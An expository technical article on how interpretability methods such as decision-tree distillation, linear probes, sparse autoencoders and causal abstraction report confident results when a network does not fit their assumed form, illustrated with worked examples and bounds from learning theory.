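# What interpretability methods report when a model does not fit their assumptions

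## What it means for a model to lie outside an explanation's form

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A trained network performs a long chain of arithmetic on each input, and each layer produces lists of intermediate numbers called activations. No engineer decided what those numbers stand for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

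An explanation has to be much simpler than the network for people to follow it. Every method therefore uses a simple form chosen in advance, such as a small decision tree or a single direction in activation space, and looks for the best explanation of that form. The result may be a good description if the form can express how the network computes. When it can't, the researcher still nearly always gets the best available tree or direction, in the usual format and often with a respectable score. Statisticians call this situation misspecification and have written about it since the 1960s.

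### Questions, class and error measure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) offers a vocabulary that covers most methods. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used in place of the target model (the trained network under study) to answer a question about it. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

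To set up such a task, a researcher has to decide which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure a wrong answer. The questions may be observational (what does the network output on this sentence?) or interventional (what would it output if someone forced this activation to the value 2?), and a probability distribution $\mu$ sets how much each one counts. The admissible explanations form the hypothesis class $\mathcal{E}$, for example all decision trees with at most 16 leaves. A discrepancy $D$ turns the gap between the true answer and the explanation's answer into a number. The risk of an explanation $e$ is its expected error over the questions:

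$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that one gets from $e$. Even the best explanation in the class usually has some error left, and this is the residual risk:

$$\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e)$$

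If it is high, no admissible explanation answers the questions well. The formula includes no cut-off, so how high is too high is a matter of judgment.

In practice nobody finds the exact minimum. A researcher with finite data ends up with some estimate $\hat{e}$, and its risk splits into two parts:

$$L_\mu(\hat{e}) = \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e) + \Big( L_\mu(\hat{e}) - \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} L_\mu(e) \Big)$$

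More data and a better search shrink the bracket but not the residual risk. Learning theory makes the same distinction for networks themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) separates what a class of functions can represent from whether training finds a good member of that class and whether that member holds up on new data.

Enlarging the class of explanations can never raise the residual risk, because the minimum then runs over more candidates. But there are two reasons not to enlarge it until the residual risk vanishes. First, people can simulate in their heads only models with a handful of interacting parts, as Méloux and colleagues note, so the class is small on purpose. Second, a very flexible class tends to contain many incompatible explanations that all fit. An explanation that a person can use will therefore normally misfit the model to some degree, and the practical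 issue is whether anyone notices how large the misfit is.

### Four methods and what their classes leave out

In tree distillation, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and fits a decision tree to its outputs instead of the real labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts TREPAN, a method from 1995, among the early examples. Each node of an ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tree divides the input space into boxes and gives one answer per box. A diagonal boundary is outside the class of small trees because a tree can only approximate it with a staircase, and a closer approximation needs more steps.

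The usual score is fidelity, the share of held-out inputs on which the tree and the network agree. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to networks that coordinate simulated drones. Fidelity was 78.2% when the trees used the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes, and 97.9% when they used 50 hand-designed candidate features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from neighbouring drones. The hypothesis class therefore depends on the features a tree may use as well as its size, and poor features can lower fidelity by about twenty points. Size matters too, because large trees are hard to read. At a depth of 15, these had about 1,800 leaves each.

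A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen variable from the activations at one layer of a frozen network. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), wrote that probes "only measure the level of linear separability" of the features at a layer. A linear classifier can only separate groups with a flat boundary. Suppose a network marked true statements with activation vectors of length 1 and false ones with vectors of length 2, pointing in all directions. Measuring the vectors' lengths would distinguish the two groups, but no flat boundary could separate them.

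*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of such arrangements, including a recurrent network that keeps token positions in concentric shells and language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. These examples refute the strong form of the hypothesis, which is that networks represent all their features as directions. The weak form, that networks represent some features that way, is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues also found that a substantial share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools.

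**Sparse autoencoders.** An SAE rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write it as

$$z = g(W^{\mathsf T}x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

where the columns of the matrix $D$ (not the discrepancy above) are the dictionary's directions, and $z$ holds one non-negative number per direction, most of them zero. Each entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each input, is a latent. Training rewards a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and few active latents, in the hope that each latent will match one concept. The usual score is explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces.

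*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes each reconstruction as lying in a cone spanned by a few fixed directions. The choice of the function $g$ narrows the class further. With the common ReLU and JumpReLU functions, a latent is active on one side of a plane, so Hindupur and colleagues conclude that a single latent can match a concept only if the concept is linearly separable from the others. The TopK variant, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, can separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of latents on every input and so suits only concepts of equal dimension. A concept whose values run around a curve fits none of these forms well. An SAE can still reconstruct the curve by covering it with several latents, but then no single dictionary entry represents the concept.

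**Causal abstraction** starts from a guess at the algorithm a network uses. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) sets out the theory. For example, the guess might be that a network adds three numbers by computing $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. The researcher picks an alignment map, which specifies where and how the activations encode $S$. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 2, 3, but replaces the part of the state that should hold $S$ with the same part from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the guess is right, $S$ becomes 9 and the output changes from 6 to 12. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

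Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) equals one minus the risk if every swap counts equally and each wrong output has a loss of 1. If the best achievable IIA is 0.80, the residual risk is therefore 0.20. The class of explanations consists of the guessed algorithm combined with every alignment map of a permitted type. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the map is a learned rotation that assigns groups of orthogonal directions to the algorithm's variables. This class does not cover networks that reach their answers by other steps, such as looking up small sums in a memorised table and running a carrying procedure on large ones.

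### A straight line fitted to y = x²

All of this happens in miniature when someone fits a straight line to a parabola. Let the target model take one number $x$ and return $x^2$, with no noise. The hypothesis class is all lines $a + bx$. The questions ask for the output at inputs drawn from some distribution, and the error measure is the squared difference. The best line is then

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}, \qquad a = \mathbb{E}[y] - b\,\mathbb{E}[x]$$

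The least-squares line for $y = x^2$ is flat when the inputs are spread evenly over $[-1, 1]$. Because the inputs have mean 0, the covariance of $x$ with $x^2$ is the mean of $x^3$, which is also 0 because negative and positive inputs cancel. The slope is therefore 0, and the intercept is the mean of $x^2$, which is 1/3. The line's mean squared error is 4/45, the entire variance of $y$, so $R^2$, the share of the variance that the line reproduces, is 0.

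When the inputs are spread uniformly over $[0, 1]$, the variance of $x$ is 1/12 and its covariance with $x^2$ is $1/4 - 1/2 \cdot 1/3 = 1/12$, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$. The mean squared error of $y = x - 1/6$ is 1/180, and $R^2 = 1 - (1/180)/(4/45) = 0.9375$, which many people would accept as a good fit. At $x = 3$, however, the line predicts 2.83 instead of the correct value, 9.

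Two more intervals fill in the picture:

| Inputs | Best line | Mean squared error | R² | Prediction at x = 3 (truth: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | y = 0.33 | 0.0889 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | y = 0.08 | 0.0056 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 0.17 | 0.0056 | 0.9375 | 2.83 |
| 2 to 3 | y = 5x − 6.17 | 0.0056 | 0.997 | 8.83 |

Every row gives a definite, precise answer. With 10,000 inputs drawn from $[-1, 1]$, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.006, so the analyst can be very confident in a slope of zero. But a confidence interval measures how precisely the data determine the best line, not whether it was sensible to fit a line. *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (Vowels, 2020) makes the same criticism of research practice, arguing that when the functional form is wrong, replications and larger samples may only reinforce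 the flawed conclusion.

The best slope also depends on the inputs. For inputs spread evenly from $s$ to $t$, it is $s + t$, so the right choice of interval can produce any slope. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) bases its definition of misspecification on this dependence, and calls a fitted quantity well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. If the target were $y = 2x$, every interval would give a slope of 2. The paper also shows that under misspecification, the random draw of inputs causes variation between samples, in addition to any noise in the outputs. The parabola has no noise, so the draw of inputs is the only source of variation.

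Buja and colleagues' definition and the residual risk can disagree, as they do on the interval $[0, 1]$. The residual risk there is small, so by that standard the line is a decent explanation of the target. By Buja and colleagues' definition the line is misspecified, because its slope would change if the inputs did. Neither verdict is wrong. The residual risk depends on the questions the researcher chose to ask, which did not include $x = 3$.

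The last three rows of the table have the same mean squared error, 1/180, because the curve bends away from its best line by the same amount on every interval of length 1. Yet $R^2$ runs from 0 to 0.997, because it compares the error with the spread of $y$, and $y$ varies far more for inputs between 2 and 3 than near the bottom of the parabola. The same misfit therefore looks like total failure on one set of inputs and a nearly perfect fit on another. *The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) gets a similar result from $y = \sqrt{x}$ with a little noise. $R^2$ was 0.92 for inputs between 0 and 1, 0.70 for inputs clustered around 0.5 and 0.77 for inputs between 2 and 3. It was 0.96 for all the data together, although that line was not a good approximation in any particular region.

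Someone who suspected the misfit could detect it using only inputs in $[0, 1]$. The line passes below the curve by 1/6 at both ends and above it by 1/12 in the middle, so a plot of the errors against $x$ shows a U. At $x = 0$ the line predicts a negative square. Another check is to fit a richer class of functions and see whether the error drops, because someone who saw only the line's error could mistake it for noise. The course page *The CEF and Best Linear Predictor* does this for a noisy parabola with symmetric inputs. The plain average and the best line both have a mean squared error of 0.401, while a cubic reaches 0.311, about the same as the true curve.

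### Errors that are easy to confuse with misspecification

Méloux and colleagues list misspecification as one of four ways an explanation can fail, along with estimation error, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. It helps to distinguish them because they require different remedies.

Estimation error comes from finite data and an imperfect search. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 neurons for a correlation with the sentiment of a sentence, and none of them is related to it. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of these, and most of the 50 would also fail on fresh sentences. By contrast, a straight line fitted to fresh points from the parabola would be flat every time.

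In a non-identifiable task, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so a good fit does not show which one is correct. Méloux and colleagues give a small example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To find the circuit responsible for the output, a researcher sets the nodes outside a candidate circuit to 0 and checks that the output stays the same. $A$ alone passes with zero error, as do $B$ alone and the pair. Looking for the smallest circuit does not help, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. Forcing $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 does help, because the network then outputs 1, while the explanation "only $B$ matters" predicts 0. Only the pair predicts the output correctly under every such intervention.

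The residual risk in this example is zero throughout, so nothing is misspecified. As with the parabola, more data would not help. Better questions would help here, whereas no question about the parabola's outputs will make a line fit it well over a wide range. The two problems are harder to separate in real cases. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines errors that language models make on medical questions. Two different sets of directions sorted these errors into three types with almost the same accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%, so accuracy gives no reason to call either set the model's own. Both accuracies are also low enough to leave open whether directions were the right form.

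Even when an explanation fits uniquely and very well, researchers can claim something the method did not measure. A probe measures whether a linear classifier can recover a variable from the activations, but researchers often report that the network computes or uses the variable. Recovery doesn't establish this, since a probe can beat chance even on a network with random weights. Tree distillation can lead to the same mistake. Frosst and Hinton trained trees on a network's outputs in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), and said that the tree mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". High fidelity therefore supports claims about what the network outputs, but not about how it computes those outputs.

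Misspecification usually causes harm through this kind of mismatch. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, Belinkov notes that people commonly take a low probe score to mean that the property is absent from the representation. The flat line can be misread in the same way. The best line on $[-1, 1]$ does have slope zero, but it would be false to conclude that $x$ has no effect on $y$, because the model's output depends only on $x$.

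## Decision trees fitted to networks that no small tree can match

Decision trees, like straight lines, are simple enough that we can calculate exactly what happens when the target does not fit their form. The result depends heavily on the target. If a network computes the parity of many bits, no small tree predicts its output better than guessing. But a tree with 16 leaves agrees on 97% of inputs with a network that compares two numbers, even though that network uses none of the tree's thresholds.

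### From a network to a tree

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a typical procedure. It only requires running the target model on chosen inputs, so it works for networks and other models.

1. Estimate the distribution of the inputs, so that new ones are available in any number. Bastani and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs.
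2. Start with a single leaf that gives the network's most common answer everywhere.
3. Pick a leaf, draw new inputs that end up in it, and label them by running the network.
4. Consider every split of the form "is feature $i$ at most $t$?" and keep the one with the largest gain.
5. Repeat until the tree reaches a chosen size or no split has any gain.
6. Measure the tree's fidelity on held-out inputs.

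The gain in step 4 is a drop in Gini impurity. If the network outputs 1 on a share $q$ of a leaf's inputs and 0 on the rest, the impurity is $2q(1-q)$, which is 0 for a leaf with only one answer and 1/2 for an even mix. The gain of a split is the leaf's impurity minus the average impurity of the two new leaves, weighted by how many inputs each gets. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the split with the largest immediate gain and never revises it.

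Drawing new inputs in step 3 matters because the deeper leaves would otherwise contain only a handful of examples. Bastani and colleagues got a closer match than CART, a standard tree algorithm, on all twelve benchmark problems. They also prove that with enough samples, the extracted tree agrees with the one the same greedy procedure would build from infinite data. The proof covers estimation error but doesn't limit how much that ideal tree can differ from the network. They nevertheless treat the tree as an account of the mechanism, writing that if it is a good approximation, it "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model".

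### Parity of k bits

Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its $k$ input bits are 1, and all $2^k$ inputs are equally likely. Fixing one bit does not help predict the output, because the network outputs 1 on half the inputs where that bit is 0 and half the inputs where it is 1. The impurity is 1/2 before and after every split, so every gain is zero. With infinite data, the procedure stops at a single leaf. With finite data, some splits look slightly useful by chance, and the procedure builds a tree from them.

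More splits do not rescue it. A leaf at depth less than $k$ leaves at least one bit open, so half of its inputs are odd and half are even, and it errs on half of them whatever its label. Every tree shallower than $k$ therefore has a fidelity of exactly 50%. An exact tree needs all its leaves at depth $k$, which makes $2^k$ of them: 1,024 for 10 bits and about 1.1 trillion for 40. Sizes in between gain little, because a leaf at depth $k$ covers just one input. With $m$ such leaves the best possible fidelity is

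$$\frac12 + \frac{m}{2^{k+1}}$$

so that a tree for 10 bits with 512 full-depth leaves still only gets to 75%. Parity is not a complicated function. A program can compute it by reading the bits in order and flipping one stored bit at every 1. It just happens to be about as far from a small tree as a function can be.

Low fidelity is a clear warning, but it does not prove misspecification. Suppose a network has 40 input bits and computes the parity of only two of them. A tree with four leaves matches it exactly, but no first split has any gain, so the greedy procedure again stops at 50%. The fault here is in the search, since the class of small trees contains an exact match. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes greedy tree building as a heuristic that researchers can judge against exact optima or bounds, at least on smaller problems. An exact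 search over four-leaf trees would reach 100% fidelity for the two-bit parity and 50% for the parity of all 40 bits.

The warning also depends on the test inputs. These must be held out, because a tree of unlimited depth can memorise the sample it was fitted to and reach 100% fidelity on it. An uneven input distribution can also make parity look easy. If each of 10 bits is 1 only 1% of the time, the number of ones is even on about 91% of inputs, so a single leaf that always predicts "even" has a fidelity of about 91%.

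### A comparison of two numbers

Now suppose the network takes two inputs, spread evenly over the unit square, and outputs 1 when $x_1 > x_2$. The boundary is the diagonal, which a tree has to approximate with a staircase.

One such tree cuts the square into 8 vertical strips of width 1/8, using seven thresholds on $x_1$. Within each strip it uses one threshold on $x_2$, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip, and outputs 1 below it, for a total of 16 leaves. In each strip, the tree is wrong in the two small triangles between the diagonal and the threshold. Their short sides are 1/16 long, so each has an area of 1/512. The 16 triangles together cover 1/32 of the square, so the fidelity is 96.9%.

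With $n$ strips the error is $1/(4n)$:

| Strips | Leaves | Share of inputs with an error | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 1/8 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 1/16 | 93.8% |
| 8 | 16 | 1/32 | 96.9% |
| 16 | 32 | 1/64 | 98.4% |

By the standard Bastani and colleagues propose, a tree with 97% fidelity should mirror the network's computation. But this tree contains 15 thresholds, while the network has none and may only subtract one number from the other and check the sign. A reader who took the tree as a description of the network might wrongly conclude that something changes when $x_1$ passes 0.5.

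The tree also incorrectly predicts the effects of some interventions. Adding the same amount to both numbers doesn't change which is larger, so it never changes the network's output. At (0.26, 0.30), the tree outputs 1 because 0.30 is below that strip's threshold of 0.3125. Adding 0.02 to both numbers gives (0.28, 0.32), where the tree outputs 0. The network outputs 0 at both points.

All the tree's errors lie close to the diagonal boundary. Inputs whose coordinates differ by less than 1/32 make up about 6% of the square, and the tree is wrong on 38% of them. An average over the whole square is therefore the wrong score if the explanation is meant for close decisions.

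A researcher can notice the misfit without knowing the rule in advance by plotting fidelity against tree size. If the target were a tree with 16 leaves, a good search would reach 100% at 16 and stay there, but here each doubling of the leaves only halves the error. Another way is to offer the tree more features. With $x_1 - x_2$ as a candidate, a single split at 0 is exact. Farooq and Iqbal's hand-designed features may have helped for a similar reason, since distances already combine several of the raw numbers. But a researcher has to think of the right feature, and a fidelity of 97% gives little reason to look for one.

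### What to compare a fidelity score with

The constant answer that scored 91% on the uneven parity task shows why fidelity needs a reference point. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds one into the score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}$$

Here $D(g,f)$ is the average disagreement between the surrogate $g$ and the target model $f$, and $D(r,f)$ is the average disagreement between a simple reference predictor $r$ and $f$ on the same inputs. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the reference does better. If $D$ is the share of errors and the reference is the best constant answer, the single leaf on the uneven parity task has a skill of 0, despite its 91% agreement. The 16-leaf tree on the diagonal task still has a skill of 0.94, because a constant answer is wrong on half the square.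 The correction therefore identifies trivial surrogates, but it does not detect when a surrogate imitates the model well but works differently.

Burger's experiment shows how much the region matters. The target was a small network trained on two interlocking crescents of points. Burger chose 50 inputs close to its decision boundary, fitted a logistic model to the network's outputs around each one, and measured skill relative to a constant probability. The average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 within a distance of 0.3 from the input the model was meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the test inputs lay that close, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

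A constant prediction is an easy baseline to beat. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) instead compares surrogates with a simple model trained on the real data. A neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an $R^2$ of 0.87, against 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions reproduced 92% of their variance, but it predicted the real costs less accurately than the regression did, with an $R^2$ of 0.67.

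A faithful surrogate should repeat the network's mistakes, so one that predicts badly can still be a good explanation. The comparison is still useful because people usually want to explain a network that does something a simpler model cannot. Here that advantage was 9 points of $R^2$, and the surrogate left out 8% of the variance in the network's predictions. The two percentages refer to slightly different variances, but the missing part is clearly large enough to contain most of the network's advantage.

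In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) also fit a tree directly to the real outcomes. They compare it with 12 ways of simplifying random forests, which are models that combine the votes of many trees, on 11 simulated settings and 67 data sets. Besides agreement in predictions, they measure whether the simplified model uses the same variables as the forest. On the classification data sets, a method that extracts rules from the forest performed best overall, while in the classification simulations, a method that selects a single tree from the forest came closest to the forest's use of variables. They conclude that similar predictions alone are not enough to explain a forest.

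Checking which variables a surrogate uses would show whether it relies on a stand-in for the real cause. The check would miss the mismatch on the diagonal, because the tree and the network both use $x_1$ and $x_2$ and differ only in how they use them.

### Trees that change with the sample

A greedy tree can change completely when the sample changes a little. If two features offer almost the same gain at the top, random variation in the sample determines which one is chosen, and every split below depends on that choice. People who fit a tree to a fixed dataset can't collect more data to reduce this instability, but in distillation they can generate as many inputs as they like and label them with the network.

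Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, use this freedom to measure and control the problem. At every node they compare the best split with the alternatives and estimate the probability that one of them would score better on a fresh sample. If the total probability is too high, they draw more inputs. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the splits' scores, so halving the gap quadruples it.

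In one test, researchers used a random forest trained on simulated data whose true rule was nearly a tree, which should be close to ideal conditions. They distilled the forest into a tree 100 times each with limits of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 inputs per node. All 100 trees had the same structure only at the highest limit. Yet agreement with the forest averaged about 95%, and raising the limit did not improve it significantly. A researcher who fitted one tree with 10,000 inputs per node would have seen a good score and no sign that another run might give a different tree. On real data from an 88-question depression questionnaire, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 runs, even with a limit of 500,000 inputs per split.

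Smaller samples, which are more typical, produce much less consistent trees. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, kept a random forest fixed and distilled it 100 times into trees of depth three, each time from 1,000 new synthetic inputs. They counted two trees as the same if they used the same feature at every node, even with different thresholds. The most common tree appeared in 11% of the runs for a forest trained on breast cancer data and in 44% for one trained on mammography data. When their procedure could draw up to 100,000 inputs, these figures rose to 94% and 100%.

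The breast cancer features help explain the low figure. They include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which all measure size. Burger found a correlation of about 0.998 between the mean radius and the mean perimeter in the same data set. A tree that splits on the radius makes nearly the same predictions as one that splits on the perimeter, but a doctor reading both trees would get different accounts of which features the forest relies on.

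To measure stability, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a forest that predicts diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position. The average agreement was 52% with 2,000 samples per node and 67% with 20,000. An older method that generates fewer new inputs deep in the tree averaged 22% and 25%.

Misspecification can cause instability, though they are different problems. On the diagonal task, the splits $x_1 \le 1/2$ and $x_2 \le 1/2$ both have a gain of exactly 1/8. No amount of data breaks the tie, so about half of all runs will put $x_1$ at the top and half $x_2$. Bastani and colleagues exclude exact ties from their convergence proof because they consider them very unlikely in practice. Here the tie reflects a mismatch between the models, since the network treats the two numbers symmetrically and a tree has to split on one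 of them first.

But ties between first splits also occur when a tree fits perfectly. If the target is "$x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1", a tree with three leaves is exact whichever bit comes first. A stable first split doesn't prove a good fit either. If the rule were $x_1 > 0.9\,x_2$, the best first split would be on $x_1$, and with enough data every run would start there, but the tree would still approximate the sloped boundary with a staircase. Refitting the tree several times takes little compute and shows which parts of it depend on the draw of inputs, but it doesn't show whether the stable parts match the network.

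### A floor under the error of every small tree

When a fitted tree has poor fidelity, a better search might find a good tree, or no good tree might exist. In *Reconstructing Decision Trees*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2022) prove a bound that can sometimes determine which is the case without fitting a tree. The bound applies to functions of $n$ bits under uniform inputs.

The idea is that a small tree looks at only a few bits of any given input, so small random changes to the input will usually miss them. Let $x$ be a uniformly random input. Make a noisy copy $y$ by giving each bit, with probability $p$, a new random value. The new value equals the old one half the time, so each bit flips with probability $p/2$. The noise sensitivity of $f$ is the probability that the output changes:

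$$\mathrm{NS}_p(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq f(y)]$$

Let $T$ be the tree with at most $s$ leaves that is closest to $f$, and let $\mathrm{opt}_s$ be the share of inputs on which they disagree. This is the residual risk for the class of $s$-leaf trees. If $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ differ, then $f$ and $T$ disagree at $x$, or $T$ itself changes between $x$ and $y$, or $T$ and $f$ disagree at $y$. Hence

$$\mathrm{NS}_p(f) \le \Pr[f(x) \neq T(x)] + \Pr[T(x) \neq T(y)] + \Pr[T(y) \neq f(y)]$$

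The noisy copy $y$ is uniformly random too, so the first and last terms both equal $\mathrm{opt}_s$. The middle term is the noise sensitivity of the tree. The tree can only change its answer if at least one of the bits on the path of $x$ gets a new value, and the probability of that is at most $p$ times the length of the path. A random input reaches a leaf at depth $d$ with probability $2^{-d}$, which makes the average path length equal to the entropy of the distribution over leaves. With $s$ leaves the entropy is at most $\log_2 s$. Putting the terms together gives the bound of Blanc and colleagues:

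$$\mathrm{NS}_p(f) \le p \log_2 s + 2\,\mathrm{opt}_s$$

Solving for the error gives a floor that applies to every tree with at most $s$ leaves, however clever the search:

$$\mathrm{opt}_s \ge \frac{\mathrm{NS}_p(f) - p \log_2 s}{2}$$

The parity of $k$ bits changes when an odd number of them flip, which happens with probability $\big(1 - (1-p)^k\big)/2$. For $k = 40$ and $p = 0.05$, this is about 0.436. Since $\log_2 8 = 3$, the noise sensitivity of a tree with 8 leaves is at most 0.15 by the bound. The floor is therefore $(0.436 - 0.15)/2$, or about 14%.

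The 14% bound is loose, because the true error of every 8-leaf tree is 50%. It is easy to raise the bound to 18%, since a new value changes a bit only half the time, which halves the middle term. But the bound can never exceed 25%, because noise sensitivity is never above 1/2. Still, 14% is enough to rule out an accurate 8-leaf tree, and establishing it takes little compute. Running the network on 10,000 pairs of inputs would estimate the noise sensitivity with a standard error of 0.005.

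The bound also distinguishes between the two parity tasks on which greedy search gets 50%. For the parity of two bits out of 40, the noise sensitivity at $p = 0.05$ is 0.049, well within what an 8-leaf tree can have. The 50% on this task is therefore no reason to think that small trees can't fit the function, but it is some reason to try a better search.

High noise sensitivity is evidence that no small tree fits, but a function with low noise sensitivity can also be far from every small tree. One example is a network that outputs the majority vote of 41 bits. A few flipped bits rarely change the majority, and the noise sensitivity at $p = 0.05$ is about 0.09, so the bound puts no floor on the error of a tree with 8 leaves. But a tree of depth three tests only three of the 41 bits on any input, and even the best such tree is wrong about 40% of the time.

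### What a tolerant tester accepts and rejects

Blanc and colleagues go on to build a property tester, an algorithm that runs a function on a limited number of inputs and decides whether the function has some property or is far from having it. Their tester is tolerant, meaning it must also accept functions that nearly have the property. This matters because trained networks will rarely match a tree on every input.

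The tester compares $f$ with a single tree that splits, at each node, on the bit whose value lowers the remaining noise sensitivity most on average. This criterion finds the right split where Gini impurity fails. For the parity of two bits out of 40, learning one of the two lowers the noise sensitivity from 0.049 to 0.025, and learning any other bit changes nothing. The tester computes only the paths of the inputs it checks, rather than the whole tree, which keeps the number of runs small.

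With high probability, for a chosen size $s$ and error $\varepsilon$, it

- accepts if some tree with $s$ leaves disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs;
- rejects if every tree with up to $s^{O((\log s)^2/\varepsilon^3)}$ leaves disagrees with $f$ on more than a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$.

For functions in between, either answer is possible. Accepting therefore means that a tree of the much larger size fits, but not necessarily one with $s$ leaves.

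If $s = 8$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the unstated constant in the exponent is 1, the larger size is $8^{9000}$, or $2^{27000}$. Every function of 40 bits has an exact tree with at most $2^{40}$ leaves, so no such function, not even parity, can meet the condition for a guaranteed rejection. The result describes how the required computation grows for very large problems. For a network of ordinary size, the simple lower bound from noise sensitivity is more informative.

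Closing the gap looks hard. Blanc and colleagues prove that if a reasonably fast tester could reject every function far from trees of size $s$ itself, it would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for learning decision trees from queries under uniform inputs. They describe finding such an algorithm as a central open problem in learning theory.

Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2021), in *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree*, narrow the gap by giving up tolerance. Their tester is only required to accept functions that a tree of size $s$ computes exactly, and it rejects those far from every tree of size $2^{O(\log^2(s/\varepsilon))}$. For the same $s$ and $\varepsilon$, again with a constant of 1, that size is about $2^{40}$. This is a large improvement but still useless for 40 bits, because a tree with $2^{40}$ leaves can compute any function of 40 bits.

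They get a much stronger result by limiting depth instead of size. Another of their testers accepts trees of depth $d$ and rejects functions that are far from every tree of depth $d^2$, and it works for any distribution of inputs. With $d = 3$ it has to reject the 40-bit parity, because every tree of depth 9 is wrong on half the inputs. This tester again lacks tolerance, so a network that matched a tree of depth 3 on all but a few inputs could fail the test, although most people would be happy with the tree.

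### Using the network's activations

All these methods treat the network as a black box. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies what a researcher can gain by looking inside. The paper defines PAC-distillation (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), in which an algorithm receives the target model $f$, including its weights, along with random inputs from an unknown distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must return a member $g$ of the simpler class that disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. In ordinary learning, the algorithm would see only the sampled inputs and their labels.

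The main result concerns networks that implicitly compute a small tree, so an exact match exists but has to be found. With black-box access, finding it is NP-hard in general. Boix-Adserà adds an assumption about the activations, which is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. Each path down from the root of the tree corresponds to a combined condition, such as "$x_3 = 1$ and $x_7 = 0$". For every such condition, some weighted sum of the network's activations, with weights that are not too large, must equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Under this assumption, an algorithm can find the tree in polynomial time if the inputs are uniform. For other distributions, the time also grows with $2^r$, where $r$ is the depth of the tree.

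The algorithm has two phases. The first searches for conditions that the network represents. Starting with single bits, it trains a linear probe for each candidate, drops the candidates that the activations predict badly, and extends the rest by one bit. The list stays manageable because, as Boix-Adserà proves, activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of such conditions with small weights. The second phase uses dynamic programming to assemble the best tree from these conditions, instead of choosing one split at a time.

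In the experiments, networks learned random trees of depth two to five over 100 input bits. There were five trees for each depth. The results depended on how many candidates the search kept at each level:

| Depth of the true tree | Candidates kept | Fidelity of the five distilled trees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one |

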